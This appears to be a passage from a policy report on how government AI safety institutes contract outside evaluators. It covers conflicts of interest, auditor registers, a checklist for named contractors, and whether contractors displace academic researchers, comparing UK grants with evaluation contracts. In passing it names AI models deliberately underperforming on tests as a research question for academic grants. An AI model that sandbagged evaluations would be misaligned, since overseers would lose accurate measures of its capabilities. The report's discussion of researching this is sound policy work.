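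The strongest evidence supports changing who chooses and pays the evaluator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Each plant normally hired its own pollution auditor. For some plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors recheck part of their work. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

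The experiment changed several things at once and added payments for accuracy in the second year, so its results don't show how much the central fund achieved by itself. Measuring smoke from a chimney is also easier than measuring what a model can do, but the incentive is much the same, and the effect was large.

In a similar scheme for AI, developers would pay into a fund controlled by an institute or another independent body. That body would choose the evaluator, set the fee and recheck a sample of the evaluator's work. The AI Safety Fund pools money but is not independent, because the developers' association now chooses the recipients. Six companies promised the White House that they would hire external auditors, but this arrangement is even less like the proposed scheme because each developer will select its own auditor.

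#### Public registers

AB 1405, a bill California's legislature took up in 2025, would create a public register of AI auditors. As drafted then, it would require auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out audits required by state law, have the agency publish information about them, and let anyone report an auditor's misconduct. The bill would not normally cover tests done for a federal or foreign institute, but a government institute could adopt similar rules for its own contractors.

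A register would be most useful if it listed the AI developers among each evaluator's customers, along with its owners and large grants, all with dates. Other buyers could then use the same information, and researchers could compare it with published results. Faculty's change of ownership illustrates why the register would not help much if evaluators updated it only once a year. The published declarations of the EU's scientific panel are a partial model.

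*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared AI audits with audits in finance, health and environmental regulation. It concluded that audits alone were unlikely to hold developers to account, and that much depended on who could carry out an audit and under what rules. That fits the evidence above. A register or a disclosure form is a useful start, but paying auditors centrally and also rechecking their work has a better record of changing what they report.

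### The case for evaluators with ties

Evaluators can reasonably reply that they learned the job through their ties to developers. Someone who has tested models for a developer knows how its safeguards fit together, which settings affect a score and what a broken setup looks like. SecureBio's work on developers' tests is useful preparation for building tests for a government, and a firm that has never worked with an unreleased model might make basic mistakes with its first.

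The British institute depended on former employees of AI developers from the start. In the Frontier AI Taskforce's *Second progress report* (2023), Hogarth called persuading leading researchers to join the government his hardest challenge. The recruits he announced included Jade Leung, who had led OpenAI's work on the governance of highly advanced AI. A ban on former developer employees would have excluded some of the Taskforce's best candidates.

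This argument is strong for accepting past ties but much weaker for accepting current ones, because a scientist keeps her knowledge after selling her shares, and a firm still knows how to test a model after its licence expires. The institute can therefore ask for past experience and still limit current income, for example by barring a contractor from judging a developer that has paid it in the previous year. One year is the minimum look-back period in the EU's rules for appointed experts.

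Such a limit would be too strict for contractors that only write questions. Their work is easy to check, and they may never learn which model their questions will test. Precautions should be stricter the more freedom a contractor has to decide the result, so the person who judges whether a model is dangerous should have the fewest ties, while the person who recruits volunteers for a study can have more.

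### A checklist for three contractors

An official can ask a contractor the following questions before signing, and again before each new task:

1. Which developers pay you, and what share of your income does each provide?
2. Who owns you, and do they do business with a developer?
3. Do you sell, install or recommend any developer's models?
4. Did you help to build the model or safeguards that you would test?
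5. Will you sell this test, or one like it, to developers?
6. Do the people on this job own shares in a developer or have a job offer from one?
7. Can the institute rerun your work without you?

The table applies these questions to Faculty, SecureBio and Irregular, which wrote cyber tests for the UK institute under its former name, Pattern Labs. "Ask" marks a question that the contractor would have to answer itself.

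| Question | Faculty | SecureBio | Irregular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income from developers | OpenAI is a customer; ask for its share | Licences and projects for several developers; ask for names and shares | Has tested models for Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google; ask for shares |
| Owner's ties | Strong: Accenture is a partner of OpenAI | A nonprofit, so no shareholders; ask about large donors | Ask about investors |
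| Sells or installs models | Yes, including OpenAI's | No sign of it | No sign of it |
| Tests its own work | Possible, since it has advised OpenAI and Anthropic on safety | Likely for models it helped to filter | Possible, since it has designed defences as well as attacks |
| Sells tests to developers | Ask | Yes | Sells testing; ask whether any government tasks overlap |
| Staff ties | Chief executive is also Accenture's chief technology officer | Ask each person | Ask each person |
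| Can the institute rerun the work? | Depends on the contract | Yes, if it receives the questions and answers | Yes, if it receives the full test environment |
| Suitable work | Research on methods, or tests of developers with which neither it nor Accenture has ties | Writing questions that it does not license elsewhere, with another body judging the result | Building cyber tasks, while the institute's staff run them and review any incidents |

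## Keeping academic researchers involved

Universities employ many of the chemists, biologists and computer scientists who could build the tests that governments buy from firms. One objection to hiring contractors is that they displace these academics. A contractor might take money that would have gone to a university, or a place on a team testing an unreleased model. It might also gain influence over what an institute tests. Academics who can take part only on a contractor's terms may lose some freedom to publish.

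### What would prove displacement

To prove that contractors displaced academics, someone would have to show that academics would otherwise have had the money or the access. A shortage of universities among the winners does not prove this, because universities may not have bid, and the institute might have spent the money on staff or computing instead.

There appears to be no public example of a university coming second in a tender, an institute cancelling a grant round to pay for a contract, or a developer agreeing to admit a single outside team that turned out to be a firm. Any of these would be good evidence that contractors are displacing academic researchers. A university's losing bid would be hard to find anyway, because award notices don't name losing bidders. For Rethink Priorities' £5 million contract, DSIT recorded how many bids came from small or medium-sized firms, but not how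 many came from universities.

### Universities among the winners

The known winners include very few universities.

| Buyer | Suppliers counted | University involvement |
|---|---|---|
| US institute | Five for chemistry and biology, one for cybersecurity | None |
| UK institute | Winners of the 15 main contracts | One, a company belonging to Imperial College London |
| EU AI Office | 11 organisations named on two of the six lots | Academics from Leiden and Oxford on one lot |

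Imperial's £210,281 is just over 1 per cent of the £16.9 million total for the 15 British contracts. The European count may change, because the holders of most lots are still unclear.

These figures understate the role of academics, since firms also hire them as individual experts. But a professor who marks answers for Deloitte doesn't choose the questions, and the work doesn't build a research group at her university.

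The clearest case of direct competition between contractors and universities is outside government contracting, for grants from the developer-backed AI Safety Fund. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the fund gave grants to SecureBio and Nemesys Insights in the same round as the universities of Illinois and Toronto. More than 100 proposals competed for the money, and each grant to a company or nonprofit left less for other applicants. The Illinois project evaluates the cybersecurity risks of AI agents that can use computers, so universities can do this kind of work. Since both universities won grants, the round offers little evidence that contractors shut universities out.

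### The American consortium

The US institute has involved academics mainly through a consortium that NIST announced in November 2023 and that began work in January 2024. It started with about 200 members, including universities, companies and nonprofits, and grew to more than 280. Members sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), under which NIST cannot pay them, so a professor who takes part needs her university or another funder to cover her time. NIST has other ways to fund universities.

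NIST published statements from members when the consortium was new, before they could judge its results. Ramayya Krishnan, a dean at Carnegie Mellon University, expected it to provide a "platform for these conversations" and a resource for researchers. Cornell, the University at Albany and American University's business school made similar statements. All four had modest expectations, and none mentioned payment or access to models.

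Little is known about what the academics then did, given the lack of public records that FedScoop noted. NIST announced in 2026 that it was restarting a task group on chemical and biological security, but the group's earlier work does not appear to be public.

On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium and invited new members. The new programme gives more weight to innovation, the adoption of AI and the promotion of American technology. It has six task groups, and three of them are close to the institute's testing work:

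- one will identify gaps and open questions in the science of evaluation;
- one will write preliminary drafts of testing standards, for private standards bodies to develop;
- the restarted chemical and biological group will share methods of measurement and evaluation.

NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, last updated on 30 July 2026, projected that activities would "resume in earnest" that August, which implies that they had slowed or stopped. There is no clear public evidence that they did resume, though the consortium still formally exists and accepts applications at any time.

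A university has limited influence as one of hundreds of members, which have included BP, Amazon and a children's mental health company. Scale AI also joined, but it designs tests with the institute under a separate agreement. No university appears to have a comparable arrangement.

The rules on public comment are also awkward for academics. NIST limits what members may say about the consortium to one set paragraph, and asks them to submit opinion articles and other outside pieces for clearance before publishing. The rules reasonably prevent companies from advertising their membership as an endorsement, but they could also stop a scholar of AI policy from criticising the consortium she belongs to. NIST does not explain whether the rules apply to research papers.

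### British grants

The UK institute offers universities much more through grants than through contracts. It has run three main programmes.

The first funded research on how society can withstand failures and misuse of AI. It had an initial £4 million, due to rise to £8.5 million, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*. More than 300 teams applied and 20 won up to £200,000 each. The UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* lists the winners, and 17 of the 20 projects include at least one university. The other three went to the Alan Turing Institute, the company Newtons Tree, and a team from the Health and Safety Executive and Emlyn Square. If all 17 received the maximum, universities and their project partners shared £3.4 million, about 16 times the value of Imperial's contract.

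Few of these projects resemble the work the institute buys from contractors. An Oxford team is studying how to evaluate and certify AI agents that operate a computer, and a researcher at King's College London is evaluating how groups of agents cooperate. Most of the others study topics such as judges' use of AI, operators' skills or the privacy of people near someone wearing an AI device.

The Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, is closer to the institute's testing work. It had a budget of £5 million, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*, and offered £50,000 to £200,000 for research on subjects such as cyber attacks and ways around safeguards. Only academic institutions and nonprofits could apply. The UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* asks for research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding". The institute could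 check that condition by asking rejected applicants whether they did the research anyway. If most did, a shortage of money is probably not what keeps academics out.

The largest programme is the Alignment Project, launched in July 2025 to fund research on making AI systems follow human intentions and stay under human control. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced 60 grants and total funding of £27 million in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It had received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions and shortlisted 101.

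The institute did not state how much of this went to universities. Economists at Yale and MIT lead one of the three projects it described in detail, researchers at Stanford lead another, and the third belongs to the nonprofit LawZero. The institute also published a list of all the winners, which is a starting point for counting those at universities.

It is also unclear whether the 60 projects account for the whole £27 million. In February the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* said the sum was available through the fund, with a second round still to come. But the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* later said the first round had awarded more than £27 million, which would make the average grant about £450,000. By then applications had closed, and the institute thought a similar programme was unlikely in 2026,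 although it expected to offer other academic grants. No public evidence links the lack of a second round to spending on contractors.

Academics have considerable influence over this fund. The UK AI Security Institute lists seven expert advisers as guiding its research focus, and five of them hold university posts, including Shafi Goldwasser of Berkeley and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montréal. But when DSIT buys a test, the institute normally writes the specification, and academics influence it only if they work there or are consulted.

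### Whether grants bring access to unreleased models

The institute does not appear to offer access to unreleased models with any of these grants. An Alignment Project grant can include money, computing, expert advice and credits for using developers' models online. Such credits normally buy access to models already on sale. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) answers applicants' questions about hardware, hiring, ethics approval and much else, but does not mention unreleased models.

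An academic's test may still be run on an unreleased model that she can't access herself. The institute told Challenge Fund applicants that it could apply their research to "real world model testing", so its staff might run a grant-holder's questions on a model before release. Most contractors also seem to have no direct access to unreleased models, so they are unlikely to have taken many places from academics.

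### Comparing grants with contracts

Taken at face value, the British grant programmes are more than twice the size of the main contracts.

| Grants | Sum | Contracts | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on society's resilience | £8.5m, if it reached its planned size | Rethink Priorities and Prolific | £10.0m |
| Challenge Fund | £5.0m | The other 13 main contracts | £6.9m |
| Alignment Project | £27.0m | | |
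| **Total** | **£40.5m** | **Total** | **£16.9m** |

The totals are weak evidence that academics do well overall. The grant figures are mostly budgets, not records of payments to universities, and nonprofits and companies can win some of the money. Some of the funding also comes from outside the British government. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, about a fifth of the total. According to Amii (2026), an AI institute in Alberta, a Canadian research programme is paying for four Canadian researchers' projects.

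The contract total leaves out smaller contracts and any that DSIT has yet to publish, and it includes money that suppliers pass on, such as Prolific's payments to study participants. Two weeks before the institute announced a bounty for new evaluations, DSIT also awarded Smarter Society a contract to run an evaluation fund. That contract probably paid for the bounty, so some of the money may have gone to academics.

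Academic grants and evaluation contracts differ most in the work they pay for. A grant for a mathematical theory of AI oversight does not replace a contract for 500 questions about viruses. British universities receive plenty of support for theory and for studies of AI in society, while firms and nonprofits build most of the tests for dangerous capabilities. The evidence fits this division of labour better than the idea that contractors are displacing academics.

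Academics fare worse in the United States. NIST's known contracts for building tests are worth up to about $5.1 million, but none is with a university, and the consortium's members are unpaid.

### Barriers that favour firms

Lack of time is probably the most common obstacle. DSIT allowed a month for its chemistry and biology tender, but even that is tight for a professor who needs her university's research office to approve the costs and its lawyers to approve the terms. Consultancies, by contrast, employ staff to write bids.

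Starting on time is even harder. In 2025 an applicant to the Alignment Project complained that a start within about two weeks of the decision "does not allow time for recruitment of any researchers". The UK AI Security Institute recommended four to six months for projects it funded directly. If a university took three months to hire someone for a six-month project, half the project period would pass before work began. The institute replied that applicants could build recruitment into their timetable or ask for a later start, and that neither time limit was absolute. A contractor that had to test a model before its release could not expect the same flexibility.

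Funding terms can be rigid. The UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply* gives successful applicants a week to sign a standard agreement, which they cannot negotiate when the money comes from the institute. The agreement ends if the lead researcher moves to another university. Most doctoral students cannot lead a project because the lead needs an employment contract.

Vetting and secrecy do not suit university laboratories, where students come and go and many are from abroad. Even in the unclassified US consortium, a university's agreement with NIST must name everyone who contributes, including temporary helpers, and a new student cannot contribute until NIST signs an amendment. Secret test questions are also unsuitable for a thesis, which examiners have to read and universities usually make public.

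Fixed deliverables suit academics who know in advance what they can produce, such as a chemist who agrees to write 200 questions by March. They are riskier for a researcher who is trying to find out whether a new testing method works, because a contract that pays only for a working test would leave her unpaid if the method failed.

Almost everyone in a university needs to publish. A firm can list a government client and move on to the next job, but a young researcher who has spent two years on secret work has little to show an appointments committee. British grants are more flexible. Recipients own what they create and give the funders a licence to use it. However, the UK AI Security Institute decides on any limits to publication case by case, so applicants can't be sure what they will be allowed to publish before they commit.

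Insurance is less clearly a barrier, because a large university could survive a claim that would ruin a small firm. Still, a professor may find that her university's policy does not cover damage caused by a model under test, and lawyers could take months to resolve the question.

Some grant rules favour universities. A business that sells goods or services may be ineligible for the Alignment Project if it has received more than £315,000 in certain British public grants over three years, a limit that generally does not apply to academic institutions. The UK AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund at first paid only when a project was complete. After applicants asked for changes, the institute's *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund* announced monthly payments.

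### Whether contractors help academics

Contractors can give academics work they would not have found alone. The contractor handles the bid, the reporting and the insurance while the academics do the science. Technopolis brought Leiden and Oxford researchers into its European contract, and Deloitte planned to subcontract the laboratory studies in its £950,000 British contract. The studies' share, about £85,500, could pay for a useful piece of university research.

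Academics might also use the tests that contractors build, but only if the institute releases them. The UK institute published dozens of evaluations as Inspect Evals in November 2024 so that other researchers could run them. But firms mostly build the most sensitive tests, which are the least likely to become public.

Contractors could also plausibly free grant money for deeper research by doing routine work, but there is no public evidence of this. An institute could instead spend any savings on more testing.

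The argument that using contractors narrows the range of people who work on evaluations is more persuasive over the long term. Earlier suppliers tend to win again, so experience of testing for governments builds up in a few organisations. If universities rarely do this work, they will train fewer people who can do it, and institutes will have fewer suppliers to choose from in ten years. Academics are also the people most likely to question whether a test measures what its builder claims, but they need to see the test to do so.

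However, replacing firms with universities would not produce neutral evaluators. The Alignment Project takes money from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, so its university projects may have an indirect tie to developers. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that OpenAI says its money does not influence which projects are chosen, and that a separate organisation, Renaissance Philanthropy, administers its contribution. OpenAI also argued that outside research "remains essential", but that developers are best placed to do work that needs advanced models and large-scale computing. Developers have that advantage at present partly because they decide who else can use their unreleased models.

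### Ways to include academics

No single remedy provides money, access, influence and freedom to publish.

| Remedy | Money | Access to unreleased models | Influence over tests | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint bids with a firm | A share of the contract | Only if the contractor has it | Some | Depends on the contract |
| Publication after a fixed delay | None | None | None | Good |
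| Secondment to the institute | A salary | Good | Good | Limited |
| Grants reserved for academics | Good | None at present | Some | Usually good |
| Release of older tests | None | None | A little, through criticism | Good |

Joint bids are the easiest to arrange, because buyers can invite them without changing any rules. But the university could become a junior partner whose doubts never reach the institute. The contract should name the academics, state what they will be paid, and let them report problems to the institute directly. A buyer could also require part of a large contract to go to universities. Ten per cent of a £5 million contract would be £500,000, more than twice the largest Challenge Fund grant.

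A fixed delay before publication has almost no downside, and the 90-day rule suggested earlier for contractors would suit academics too. Having a fixed date matters more than the length of the delay, because a researcher on a two-year post can plan around a three-month wait but not around an official's promise to consider publication later.

Secondments are the best way to give academics access to unreleased models, since a seconded academic works under the same rules as the institute's staff. The UK AI Security Institute has done something similar since it began as the Taskforce, which recruited professors from Oxford and Cambridge in its first 11 weeks. The university loses a teacher for a year or more, so the institute should pay for a replacement. The academic has to accept that some results will stay secret, but she can take a better understanding of testing back to her students.

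Reserved grants work well for questions that nobody needs answered before the next release, such as how to tell whether a model is deliberately underperforming on a test. Britain's Challenge Fund is an existing example. An institute could improve on it by running a grant-holder's finished test on an unreleased model and sharing the scores with the grant-holder once the model is public. The developer's access agreement would have to allow this.

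A test becomes less valuable to an institute when models get nearly every question right or when a better test replaces it. Releasing it then lets academics check the answer key and compare the scores with their own measurements. The institute can do this only if its contract with the contractor that built the test allows it. Questions that would teach someone to make a weapon should stay secret however old they are.

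An institute with little money should start with joint bids and fixed publication dates. One with a budget like Britain's can also afford secondments and reserved grants. Either could help settle the argument about displacement by publishing how many universities bid for each contract, much as DSIT already does for small firms.
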